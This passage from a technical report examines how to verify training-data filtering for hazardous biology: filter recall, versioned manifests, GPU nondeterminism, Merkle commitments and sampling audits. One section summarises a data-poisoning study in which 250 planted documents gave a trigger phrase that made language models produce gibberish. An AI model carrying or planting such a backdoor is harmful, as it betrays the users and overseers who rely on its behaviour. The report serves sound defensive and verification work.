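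missed = removed × (1 − recall) / recall

If the filter's recall is 98%, about 35,000 hazardous documents remain in the training data, compared with about 192,000 if it is 90%. The table shows how the number remaining changes with the assumed recall.

| Assumed share of discards that are hazardous | Missed at 98% recall | Missed at 90% recall | Missed at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,000 | 38,000 | 345,000 |
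| 1 in 20 | 35,000 | 192,000 | 1,726,000 |
| 1 in 9 | 78,000 | 426,000 | 3,835,000 |

The bottom row roughly matches Llama's labels, which classified about 11% of some 75,000 flagged web pages as target documents. But those documents cover only harmless biology related to the hazardous material, so hazardous text must be rarer, and even the top row may be too high. The table includes a 50% column because the word list's recall on web pages is unknown.

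Even 35,000 missed documents would be only about 0.009% of the retained corpus. But a model may train on a missed document more than once. In the source corpus of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, documents rated highly for quality appeared two to seven times, and quality filters tend to rate well-written technical reviews highly.

### Whether small numbers of documents matter

In a study of sabotage, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each document contained normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the finished model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with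 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models will need more accurate classifiers to be as safe as smaller ones. In the one-in-20 example, missing at most 250 documents would require a recall of about 99.986%, and no published biology filter has demonstrated recall close to that.

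Planted triggers are a poor model of scientific knowledge, though. All 250 documents repeated the same association between a phrase and the nonsense that followed it, and an attacker can choose a phrase that hardly occurs elsewhere, so nothing in the clean data weakens that association. 250 missed biology documents would cover different organisms, methods and problems. Many of their facts would appear only once or twice, in different words, and the model would have to connect them correctly to be useful in a laboratory. Even the crude trigger association needed a good deal of repetition, since the attack failed with 100 documents.

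The comparison with random trigger phrases is only partly reassuring. O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents. If that is right, a handful of documents may be the only source of some facts, and missing those few would matter a great deal. A model that has learned general biology from the retained documents can also connect a stray fact to what it already knows, which it can't do with a random trigger phrase.

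### Experiments with deliberate misses

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of misses more directly, by creating them on purpose. In their Spanish trial, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, hid a chosen share of the Spanish stories from the filter, and measured how well the finished model predicted Spanish. The model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few Spanish stories got past the filter, and at a miss rate of 1% it was already measurably better than that of a model trained with a perfect filter. When they varied false alarms as well as misses, ordinary filtering could match gradient masking at removing Spanish only if its recall was perfect. Gradient masking's advantage was especially large when recall was between 40% and 80%.

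Judging by the reported token counts, even a miss rate of 1% in this experiment came to about seven million tokens, or somewhat more than 1% of everything the model read. A language is also unusually easy to learn from missed documents. Almost every Spanish story gives practice in the same common words and grammar, so missed stories reinforce one another much as the planted ones did, whereas virology papers overlap far less.

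The same team's experiment on English Wikipedia had more natural filtering errors. They removed biology articles using Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which gave each article one topic, so any biology in articles filed under medicine or chemistry stayed in. Even so, the filtered model predicted biology text only as well as an unfiltered model would have with 5% of the compute. A stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science lowered this to 4%, so leaving those articles in had made almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues are cautious about this result because a frontier model may learn much more than their small one from the few examples a filter misses.

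Rathi and Radford randomly flipped a share of the labels from their best token classifier, which already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. Flipping one label in ten, for example, raises the error rate to about 19%. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further errors mattered less and less. This suggests that improving a good classifier helps more than improving a bad one. But the flips went in both directions, so the experiment mixes misses with false alarms. Random flips also scatter the misses across the corpus, leaving isolated words and phrases in passages that the filter otherwise removes, whereas real misses cluster. A classifier that does not recognize laboratory slang will miss whole discussions written in it, and those may teach a model more than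 the same number of scattered words.

Another experiment tested the effect of starting the filter late, which is equivalent to missing everything until it starts. Starting 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective.

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a model of about one billion parameters trained on filtered data needed only some 100,000 tokens of PubMed text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. An attacker supplies that text all at once after training, which is surely more effective than the same amount scattered through the corpus. Part of the improvement may also come from the model learning the style of abstracts. In *Deep Ignorance*, which tested question answering, filtered models resisted further training on 300 million tokens. The tolerable number of misses seems to depend heavily on the task, and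 nobody has varied the number of missed documents on a truly hazardous subject in a model of commercial size.

Even perfect recall would not guarantee that a model lacks the hazardous capability. In one experiment in *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, a model trained on a set labelled as having 0% unsafe images still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. The 0% figure depends on the program that labelled the set, but *No Safe Dose* argues that images the filter missed do not explain the result. Text may have a similar problem. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, while some passages without such knowledge may still improve a model's medical ability.

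### Lowering the threshold, and what it costs

A developer with an imperfect classifier can lower its threshold to catch more of the unwanted text. Rathi and Radford argue that even bad classifiers can make good filters this way, because an aggressive filter removes a larger share of the unwanted text than of the harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. They tested this by gradually lowering the threshold to remove a growing proportion of all tokens. If the model was large enough, more aggressive filters gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping everything else. But at any given model size, they also made the model worse at the other subjects as well as medicine.

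However, the classifier in that experiment was their best one, run at increasingly aggressive settings. The conclusion about bad classifiers is an extrapolation, and it holds only if the documents a bad classifier misses score just below the threshold. Some will score near zero, and the developer could remove those only by discarding nearly everything. If the filter begins with a word list, some will never get a score because the list didn't flag them. Lowering the classifier's threshold to zero in *Deep Ignorance* would remove every document that the list had flagged, but recall could not exceed the list's own recall. Rathi and Radford also compared classifiers of different quality while holding the share of removed tokens at 20%, and the better classifiers made better filters.

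Stricter filtering mainly harms the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. In the Wikipedia experiment, the stricter filter was only slightly better at suppressing biology than the weaker one. But in medicine, chemistry and earth science, the weaker filter set the model back as much as losing 7% of its compute would have, and the stricter one as much as losing 67%. The stricter filter removed whole topics instead of lowering a threshold, but the extra documents removed by a low threshold also come from subjects close to the hazardous one, such as vaccine research and public health.

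O'Brien and colleagues found a milder version of the trade-off when they trained one model with the word list and classifier working together throughout. It scored 25.7% on the completion test and averaged 57.4% on the general tests, against 24.4% and 55.5% for the model trained with the strong filter. The two models' multiple-choice scores were practically the same. Differences this small between single training runs could be partly due to chance, but the results give no sign that the many extra documents the strong filter removed would have added much to a model's knowledge of the dangerous subject.

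### What a recall target has to specify

An agreement that required 98% recall without specifying the test documents would let each developer choose them. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* would meet that requirement on research papers, but its recall on web pages is unknown.

The parties first have to choose the population of documents over which to measure recall. A shared test set is convenient and allows a fair comparison between filters, but recall on it is a poor guide to recall on a developer's data if that data looks different. The parties could instead measure recall on each developer's own corpus as it stood at ingestion. This is the recall they care about, but it is much harder to measure because someone has to find the hazardous documents that the filter missed.

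Changing the definition of the hazard also changes recall, even if the filter stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP questions as their target instead of writing a definition. Rathi and Radford defined medicine to include virology and immunology but not epidemiology, public health or psychiatry, so a paper on how an epidemic spreads could count as harmless. An agreement on pathogens would presumably use a different definition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. This is some reason to define the hazard broadly, although a broad definition removes more harmless text. The agreement should specify who applies the definition and what happens when they disagree.

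Each language and format needs its own minimum recall, because an average can hide a near-total failure in one of them. The main corpus in *Deep Ignorance* was in English. Suppose that 95% of the hazardous documents in a multilingual corpus are in English, and that the filter catches 98% of those but only 10% of the rest. Overall recall would still be almost 94%, and a developer could truthfully report that figure for a filter that barely works in Russian or Chinese. Overall recall can also hide poor performance on lecture transcripts, scanned tables and computer code.

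The unit of counting can change the result just as much. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens, while their document classifier marked 18% as medical. At least 59% of documents therefore contained some medical text but would have passed the filter. A document filter could have excellent recall when measured by document and still leave much of the medical text in small pieces. It is uncertain whether small pieces matter, but Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from scraps of it in English documents. The parties should also decide whether a document that appears seven times counts once or seven times.

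Finally, the confidence level matters because any test measures recall on a finite number of documents. *Deep Ignorance* reports 98.02% recall on 9,782 target documents, but three quarters of those are rewrites of the others, so they are not independent evidence. Counting only the 2,444 original papers gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 97.5% to 98.6%, so the test does not establish at that confidence level that recall is at least 98%, even on papers. If a filter missed none of them, 149 independent hazardous documents would be enough to show at least 98% recall with 95% confidence. But a filter with a true recall of 99% would fail that test more than three times in four. A larger test that tolerates a few misses would be fairer to the developer, but the experts would have to find and label many more hazardous documents.

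## Fixing the classifier version and its settings

A test of recall applies to one exact version of a filter. If the developer changes the program that extracts text from web pages, or a software update changes how the classifier rounds numbers, the old result may no longer hold. The parties therefore have to fix everything that can change the filter's decisions, much of which is outside the classifier.

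### What can change a verdict

A web page arrives as HTML, and an extraction program picks out the parts that count as text. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used extractors on the same raw pages, then filtered each result for quality and removed duplicates in the same way. Only one of the extractors yielded a surviving version for 61% of the pages that survived. A hazard filter may be less sensitive to the choice of extractor than a quality filter, but the extractors differ in ways that would affect a word list. One of them, jusText, generally drops tables, so a page whose listed terms are all in a table would never reach the classifier. That is harmless if the model trains on the same text without the table, but if the developer trains on a different extraction that keeps the table, it enters the training data unscreened. An agreement should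 therefore require the developer to run the filter on the exact text that the model will train on.

Matching against the word list depends on spelling. The list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "il-7rα", which the program will miss if an earlier step has changed the Greek letter to "alpha". Differences in capitals, hyphens and plurals cause the same problem. The rule for sending a document on to the classifier also does not specify whether a listed term that occurs twice counts once or twice.

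A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, and another program groups the tokens into chunks. O'Brien and colleagues' description of their classifier omits the chunk length, any overlap between chunks and the numerical precision of the scoring, all of which can shift a score. The rule for combining chunk scores also matters, because averaging them instead of using the highest would let one hazardous page pass inside a long harmless book. The threshold needs a rule for documents that score exactly 0.0105, since the paper only describes keeping those that score below that value and removing those that score above it.

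Some settings are easy to overlook because nobody chose them. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard template for one Llama model inserts a date into every prompt, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different input. This would affect a filter that prompts a language model, as one of Chen and colleagues' candidates did. Cooper and colleagues also found that the published code for a method proposed in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) stored one layer of the model in a different number format from the rest, contrary to the stated design. If an agreement had fixed only the description of that method, it would have been unclear whether the description or the code was binding.

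### A sample manifest

A manifest lists all the files and settings that make up one version of the filter, with a fingerprint for each file. The manifest below is for a two-stage filter modelled on the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The shortened fingerprints and any settings that the paper does not give are examples.

| File | What it fixes | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction program | Release number and options; tables kept | 3f9a…c214 |
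| Clean-up rules | Capitals, hyphens, Greek letters, plurals | b07e…19d3 |
| Word list | 6,178 terms | 5cc1…e8a0 |
| Matching program | Two different listed terms send a document on | e412…7b6f |
| Tokenizer | How text becomes tokens | 08d5…a93c |
| Classifier weights | The trained ModernBERT-Large model | 7a2b…4f01 |
| Scoring program | Chunks of 8,192 tokens, overlapping by 512; the highest chunk score counts | c96e…d258 |
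| Settings | Remove at 0.0105 or above; 32-bit arithmetic; batch size; approved GPU models | 1be7…60ca |
| Software image | Operating system, libraries and drivers | f380…2e97 |
| Reference set | 5,000 harmless documents with their expected scores | 64ad…b51e |

The parties save this list as a plain text file, the manifest, with a version number and a date. They then hash the manifest to get its own fingerprint, such as 91d4…07be. If someone deletes a single term from the word list, the word list's fingerprint changes. That changes a line of the manifest, so the manifest's fingerprint changes too. The parties can therefore cover every file in the table by writing only the manifest's fingerprint into the agreement.

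The same construction is in use elsewhere. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes C2PA, a standard under which a camera or editing program attaches a signed manifest to a photograph and binds the two with a hash. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) reduced an entire training run to a single hash.

### A matching fingerprint does not prove use

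A developer could keep the agreed files untouched on one server and screen its data with different files on another. Every fingerprint would still match, because a hash depends only on a file's contents, not on how the file was used. Balan and colleagues say that current pipelines cannot fully verify the extraction and processing of data.

In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that a committed classifier produced a given score. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work they verify. For a network with 125 million parameters, proving a single pass took over a minute. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged about 34.5 million documents in the main phase, so at a minute each, the proofs would take one machine 65 years. Re-running the pinned filter on recorded documents takes far less computation,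 but it only works if two honest runs produce matching results.

### Why the same filter can give different scores

Computers round the results of most arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,230 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. A classifier adds long lists of numbers with this kind of rounding, and a GPU splits each list into parts that it adds at the same time.

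How the GPU splits the list can depend on the batch size, which is the number of documents it processes together. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the variation in language model services to this. The company put the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open-weight model 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. Each calculation was repeatable at a given batch size, but the batch size kept changing with the load on the server. After the company rewrote the code so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the new code took 42 seconds, compared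 with 26 for the ordinary software.

A classifier does not write text, so a tiny difference cannot grow from one word to the next as it did there. But a filter compares a raw probability with a cut-off, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) points out that a model's probabilities can shift between runs even when its text stays the same.

Hardware adds further differences. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), the documentation for Nvidia's cuDNN library states that none of its routines guarantees identical bits across GPU designs. *Hawkeye* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the GPU's matrix units, which add numbers differently from one design to another. Donaghy and colleagues list subtler causes, including that one chip may round once when it multiplies and adds, where another rounds twice, and that Apple's GPUs treat some extremely small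 numbers as zero.

These differences are usually tiny if the program uses 32-bit numbers (FP32), which carry about seven significant digits. Cooper and colleagues ran the same seven matrix multiplications on three Nvidia GPU models with ordinary FP32 software. No multiplication gave identical bits on all three, but the largest discrepancies were between 0.3 and 5 parts per million of the output's scale. Rounding errors are around 10,000 times larger in BF16, a 16-bit format popular for its speed.

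### A document at the threshold

Suppose the classifier ends by computing one number, z, and turns it into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0.0105 corresponds to a z of about −4.546. If z changes by five parts per million, the score changes by about 0.0000002. In BF16, however, numbers of this size are spaced 1/32 apart, so the nearest values of z are −4.5625 and −4.53125, which give scores of 0.01033 and 0.01065. One rounding step could move a document's score across the threshold, which is a good reason for the manifest to require FP32.

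FP32 makes disputes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose a document scores 0.01049991 on the developer's H100, so the filter keeps it, but 0.01050004 on the inspector's older A100, where the filter would remove it. The results differ even though both parties ran the agreed files correctly.

We can roughly estimate how often this would happen from the figures in *Deep Ignorance*. The second training phase had about 89 million documents. Raising the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 cut the share removed from 4.96% to 2.02%, so about 2.6 million documents scored between the two. If the values of z are spread evenly across that range, about 20 documents would score within 0.0000002 of 0.0105, and about 1,100 within 0.00001. The true numbers could easily be several times higher or lower. It is safer to plan for the wider band, since small errors may build up over the classifier's many layers.

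One remedy is deterministic execution, in which everyone runs code that fixes the order of every addition. The document then has only one possible score, and any mismatch indicates a real fault. Cooper and colleagues wrote such code for the layers that do most of a language model's arithmetic and got identical bits on all three GPU models. Arun and colleagues built a similar library called RepOps. It slowed DistilBERT, a small relative of the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, by 74% to 84%. At that rate, the day-and-a-half filtering run in *Deep Ignorance* would take just under three days, which seems acceptable. A later version of RepOps also covers ordinary processors and Apple's GPUs. However, Donaghy and colleagues describe the library as proprietary, and rival states may not want their compliance to depend on one company's code.

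Two papers describe other ways to get identical scores. *EigenAI* (2026) requires a single GPU design, which is simple but excludes any party that cannot buy it. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the rounding problem by using whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, and reports identical output from different kinds of processor. In one test, however, the integer version of a language model agreed with the ordinary version on the most likely next token in 509 of 512 cases, not all of them. Converting a classifier to integers therefore changes it slightly, so the parties would have to test its recall again.

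Identical scores would also let a referee settle large disputes with little computation. Arun and colleagues propose a procedure in which two parties who disagree about a long computation compare hashes of their intermediate results until they find the first step at which they differ, and a referee recomputes only that step. The procedure gives the correct result as long as at least one party is honest. For a filter, the parties could compare hashes of their lists of verdicts, then repeatedly halve the lists and continue with a half whose hashes differ. Even with 34.5 million verdicts, 26 rounds would isolate a document on which they disagree, and the referee could then score that document.

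The parties could instead adopt a tolerance band and ignore any mismatch in which both scores lie between 0.01049 and 0.01051. They would first have to measure how much scores vary between honest runs. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this for a related problem, checking outsourced training. They ran the same training on ten GPUs, recorded how far honest results differed, and fixed the limit before the work to be checked began. With the training settings held fixed, the check rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time. They compared whole distributions of differences because a single summary number can hide a large change in a few places. An inspector should likewise compare scores document by document, since a tiny average difference could hide a few hundred reversed filtering decisions.

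A developer could exploit the band by keeping every document in its upper half, about 550 by the estimate above. The inspector might notice, because genuine rounding differences should change some verdicts from keep to remove and others from remove to keep.

The developer can close this gap by removing every document inside the band. Under this rule, the developer removes any document that scores 0.01049 or more, while the inspector objects only to a retained document that scores 0.0105 or more. The developer therefore removes the document in the example, which avoids a dispute over it. An honest developer cannot fail the check as long as the machines' scores differ by less than 0.00001. The rule removes roughly 550 extra documents out of 89 million. It looks like the best rule for routine checks, with deterministic code reserved for disputes. It does not suit an agreement that also penalises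 excessive removal, unless the inspector ignores discarded documents inside the band.

### Approving and applying updates

The filter will need new versions as researchers find hazardous documents it misses and as GPU models go out of production. A party that proposes a new version should submit its manifest before any testing, so that nobody can adjust the files in response to the results. The inspector can then run the old and new versions on the same documents and list those whose verdict changes. Chen and colleagues found that a higher test score does not guarantee a better filter, so experts should read a sample of the documents that the new version would release. The parties might let a majority approve changes that only remove more text, and require unanimity for changes that release any text.

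How much old data the developer must screen again depends on what changed.

| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| Lower or higher threshold | None, if the developer saved every chunk's score and compares it with the new threshold |
| New terms on the word list | Search all documents for the new terms; score those that now qualify |
| New classifier, tokenizer or chunk rule | Score every flagged document again |
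| New extraction program | Everything, from the raw pages onwards |
| New driver or GPU model | The reference set; more only if its scores fall outside the band |

Saved scores and raw pages therefore greatly reduce the compute needed for updates. Repeating the whole filtering run can take considerable compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took about 2,900 GPU-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. Filtering used 18% as many GPU-hours as training but under 1% of the arithmetic, presumably because it used the GPUs less efficiently.

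Screening old data again does not change a model that has already trained on it. A workable rule would apply the new classifier version to every training run that starts after a set date, and to the unused data of runs in progress. The benefit for runs in progress would be limited, since Rathi and Radford found that a filter is far less effective if it starts partway through training.

Some faults need correcting before a vote can take place. Suppose an engineer finds that the latest extraction program writes Greek letters in a new way, so dozens of listed terms have stopped matching. The agreement could let the developer correct this at once, provided that the correction only removes more text and lapses after 30 days unless approved. The developer would log the time, the reason, the engineer's name, the old and new manifest fingerprints, and the batches that the faulty version had screened,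 then screen those batches again. The inspector should receive a copy of each log entry the same day. Each entry should also include a hash of the one before it, so that inserting or backdating an entry later would change every hash after it.

### Open classifiers and secret test sets

If the classifier is open, any party can run it, compare verdicts and look for blind spots. Outsiders can point out an ambiguous rule, like the one about two listed terms, before it causes a dispute. But anyone can also reword a document until it scores 0.0104, and a developer could choose sources with hazardous text that the classifier is known to miss. An open classifier may also help someone search for hazardous text.

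Keeping the classifier secret from developers is hardly practical, since they have to run it on their own data. Few companies would accept the alternative of sending their whole corpus to an inspector. The parties can more easily keep the test documents secret. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that passing an audit on data known in advance does not guarantee passing on fresh data.

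If the test documents are secret, a developer whose filter fails on them cannot contest the labels. A biased examiner could also pick documents that the classifier is bound to miss. It would help if both sides made commitments before the test. The proposer would lodge the manifest first. The examiner would then draw test documents at random from a large pool and lodge a fingerprint of the set before running the filter. Afterwards, experts from every party could inspect the documents under suitable security and challenge the labels.

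The examiner then has to retire the set, since the parties now know what is in it. Each new version would need new documents labeled by experts. That expense is a reason to approve new versions only once or twice a year and handle urgent faults through the emergency procedure.

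## Checking that every document was screened

Once the parties have fixed a version of the filter, an inspector can check whether the developer applied it to every document. The developer commits to records of which documents came in, the filter's result for each and where each one went. The inspector then picks documents at random and reruns the filter on them.

### The protocol

1. Before screening a batch of data, the developer gives each incoming document a serial number and a random string. It hashes the number, the string, the source and the exact text together, and sends the inspector a commitment to all the resulting fingerprints.
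2. The developer states which filter it will use by giving the fingerprint of the manifest.
3. The developer runs the filter. For each document it logs the number of listed terms, the score of every chunk and the verdict, and it commits to this log.
4. The developer commits to a list of retained documents and a list of discarded ones.
5. The inspector draws serial numbers at random.
6. For each number drawn, the developer hands over the text, the random string and the log entry, with the hashes that connect them to the commitments.
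7. The inspector runs the agreed filter on the text and compares the result with the log, allowing for small score differences between machines. The inspector also confirms that the document is on the list that its verdict requires.

The developer makes the first commitment before screening so that it cannot drop a document from the inventory after seeing its score. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement for fine-tuning data, with commitments that tie each dataset's sources, licences and preprocessing to a manifest.

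### A Merkle tree of four documents

A developer could hash the whole corpus as one file, but an inspector would then need the whole file to check a single document. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the fingerprints in pairs. For documents A, B, C and D, the developer computes:

- h1, h2, h3 and h4, the fingerprints of the four documents;
- h12, the hash of h1 and h2 joined together, and h34, the hash of h3 and h4;
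- the root, which is the hash of h12 and h34.

The developer gives the inspector only the root. If the inspector later draws document C, the developer supplies C and its random string, plus h4 and h12. The inspector hashes C to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12. If the result equals the root, C is the document the developer committed to.

Each doubling of the corpus adds only one hash to the check. The main training phase in *Deep Ignorance* had 409,935,485 documents, so each check would take 29 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte at the standard 32 bytes each. Because of the random strings, h4 reveals nothing about document D.

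The inspector cannot tell from a root how many documents are under it, so they should also receive the full list of fingerprints. The list would be about 13 gigabytes for a corpus of this size and would not disclose any of the text. The inspector can use the list to recompute the root, count the entries and sample from all of them with equal probability.

A developer can commit to a false score as easily as to a true one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) notes that the same tools protect the records but do not prove that they were computed correctly.

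### Reconciling the counts

In the simplest case, the number of incoming documents equals the number retained plus the number discarded. Real pipelines also remove duplicates and edit text, so the developer has to account for those steps as well. An invented batch might look like this:

| Entry | Documents |
|---|---|
| Incoming | 1,000,000 |
| New versions created by editing | 2,000 |
| **Total to account for** | **1,002,000** |
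| Originals replaced by edited versions | 2,000 |
| Duplicates removed | 150,000 |
| Discarded by the filter | 60,000 |
| Retained | 790,000 |
| **Total accounted for** | **1,002,000** |

The totals would still balance if an engineer swapped a discarded document for a retained one, so the inspector has to compare the lists entry by entry. Every document must have exactly one outcome, and every retained fingerprint must belong to an incoming document or a logged edit.

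Edits need particular care. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that small changes to a text produce a very different hash. If a developer changed one word of a discarded document and put it back in the training data, a search for the old fingerprint would find nothing, but the comparison would show a retained fingerprint with no recorded origin. The developer could log the altered text as an edit to give it an origin, but the edited version would then need its own verdict, which the inspector could check by re-running the filter.

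Duplicates cause a similar problem, since many programs also remove near-copies and keep only one version. The developer should remove duplicates before filtering, so that the filter runs on the version that stays in the data. The inspector can ask to see a sample of the removed documents alongside the versions that were kept. O'Brien and colleagues began with a web corpus from which another organisation had already removed duplicates. An inspector would have to decide whether the inventory should start with that corpus or with the original crawl.

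Their paper also contains a small discrepancy of the kind this accounting would expose. The document counts for the eight sources listed for the second training phase add up to 88,961,637, but the paper gives the total as 89,061,637. The difference is exactly 100,000, which suggests a typing error. In an inspection, the developer would have to show that no source was missing from the list.

### How many documents to re-run

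Let f be the share of retained documents that the agreed filter would have removed. A randomly drawn retained document has a probability of 1 − f of passing the re-run, so n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one compliance failure is therefore:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 0.1%, 3,000 re-runs give a detection probability of 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. When f is small, reaching 95% takes roughly 3/f re-runs. The table applies this to the 375 million documents that the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* retained in the main phase.

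| Share that should have been removed (f) | Documents | Re-runs for 95% detection | Re-runs for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,750,000 | 300 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 375,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 37,500 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.001% | 3,750 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The required sample depends on f and hardly at all on the size of the corpus, so large violations are much easier to detect than small ones. If the developer had never run the strong filter, 8.42% of the documents would fail, and 35 re-runs would find one with 95% probability. But finding a group of 250 documents, the number that worked in the poisoning experiments, would take about 4.5 million re-runs.

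If the sample contains no failures, the inspector can be 95% confident that f is below 0.1%. There could still be up to 375,000 compliance failures and any number of classifier misses.

Inspectors can detect smaller gaps in screening with the same number of re-runs by sampling each source separately. Suppose 100,000 scanned articles skipped the filter, which would have removed 30% of them. Those 30,000 articles are 0.008% of the retained corpus, so inspectors sampling the whole corpus would need about 37,500 re-runs to have a 95% chance of finding one. If they sampled only the scanned articles, nine re-runs would give them a 96% chance.

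With a two-stage filter, the inspector can also concentrate on the documents that the word list flagged, since only those can fail. In *Deep Ignorance*, these made up 8.42% of the main corpus, so checking only them would cut the sample from 3,000 to about 250. This relies on the logged counts of listed terms, and a developer could hide a document by logging a count of zero. The inspector should therefore also run the word search on a sample of the documents logged as unflagged.

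Comparing scores as well as verdicts can expose a developer who skipped the filter and invented the log. Suppose the classifier should have scored every document, but the developer made up the scores for 2% of them, and the filter would have removed one in 20 of those. Only 0.1% of documents would have the wrong verdict, which takes 3,000 re-runs to detect. But nearly all the invented scores would be wrong, so about 150 re-runs would be enough to find one. The advantage is smaller if a word list screens documents before the classifier, because most documents then have no classifier score and a made-up count of zero matches will often be correct.

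### Who draws the sample, and when

A developer that knew the sample in advance could run the filter on those 3,000 documents and ignore the rest. If it drew the sample itself, it could choose documents that it knew would pass. Su and colleagues avoid both problems in their checks on outsourced training by selecting the parts to audit at random, and only after the provider has finished the work and posted its commitments.

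The draw should not depend on the Merkle root alone, although that would let anyone repeat it. With f at 0.1% and 3,000 re-runs, a developer has about a 5% chance of passing any one draw. It could change a random string in the corpus, compute a new root and check the resulting sample. After about 20 attempts, on average, it would find a sample with no failures and submit that root.

A developer may also worry that the inspector will choose documents to learn trade secrets. To prevent this, both sides can contribute to the draw. After the developer has lodged its roots, each side commits to a secret random number. They then reveal the numbers and combine them to generate the serial numbers. Neither side can control the result if the other chose its number at random. The agreement should also set a deadline for producing the documents and count any missing one as a failure. Otherwise a developer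 could claim to have lost the documents that would fail.

### Re-running the filter on the whole corpus

Re-running the filter on every recorded document finds every compliance failure among them, apart from disputes over documents that score near the threshold. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. This was about 18% of the chip time used for training, even though the classifier needed only about 0.25% as many arithmetic operations as training did.

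Each chip averaged 558 trillion operations per second in training. For filtering, dividing the classifier's operations by the length of the run gives only about 7 trillion. Even if that run included all the preparation with larger language models, the figure would be about 25 trillion.

O'Brien and colleagues do not explain the gap, but it has several likely causes. Their count of operations leaves out work on ordinary processors, such as the word search, and the H100s may have sat idle while other processors read files and prepared text. A small classifier also uses little of a large chip's capacity at a time, and padding short documents to match longer ones wastes some of that capacity. They trained the classifier in 32-bit arithmetic, which is much slower on H100s than the 16-bit arithmetic they used for the main model. If they also ran the classifier in 32-bit arithmetic, that would account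 for part of the gap.

An inspector planning a re-run should therefore estimate the time needed from measured chip time. A corpus ten times as large would take about 28,800 chip-hours, or 15 days on the same 80 chips. Training a model of the same size would also take ten times as long, so the share would remain 18%. For a model with ten times as many parameters, the share would fall to about 2%. Better engineering could reduce it further. If the classifier ran at a tenth of the speed the chips reached in training, the original job would take 80 chips about five hours.

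The need for access to the text is a stronger reason to sample than computing time. At the speed of the original run, one chip could do 3,000 re-runs in about a minute and 4.5 million in only 26 hours. But a sample exposes only a few thousand documents to the inspector, while a full re-run needs all of them. A full re-run would probably have to take place on the developer's premises, on machines that the inspector controls, because if the developer conducted it alone, the inspector would have to take the result on trust. The inspector could sensibly sample each batch as it arrives and do a full re-run before a major training run.

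### Proving a verdict without revealing the document

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form for AI models. The prover publishes commitments to the model and the input, along with the output, then proves that the model gives that output for that input. The output can be a limited fact about the result, so a filter proof could show that document 17 in the committed tree scores below 0.0105 on the agreed classifier without disclosing the text or the exact score.

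The proof covers only the steps in the statement. To establish the filter's whole decision, it would also have to cover the word search, the tokenizer, the division into chunks and the rule for combining scores. The arithmetic would also change, because most such systems use whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places, and Allen and colleagues note that the result can differ from an ordinary run. When *ZKTorch* (2025) converted BERT, an older relative of the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 90.1%. The parties would have to adopt the converted classifier as the agreed version and measure its recall again.

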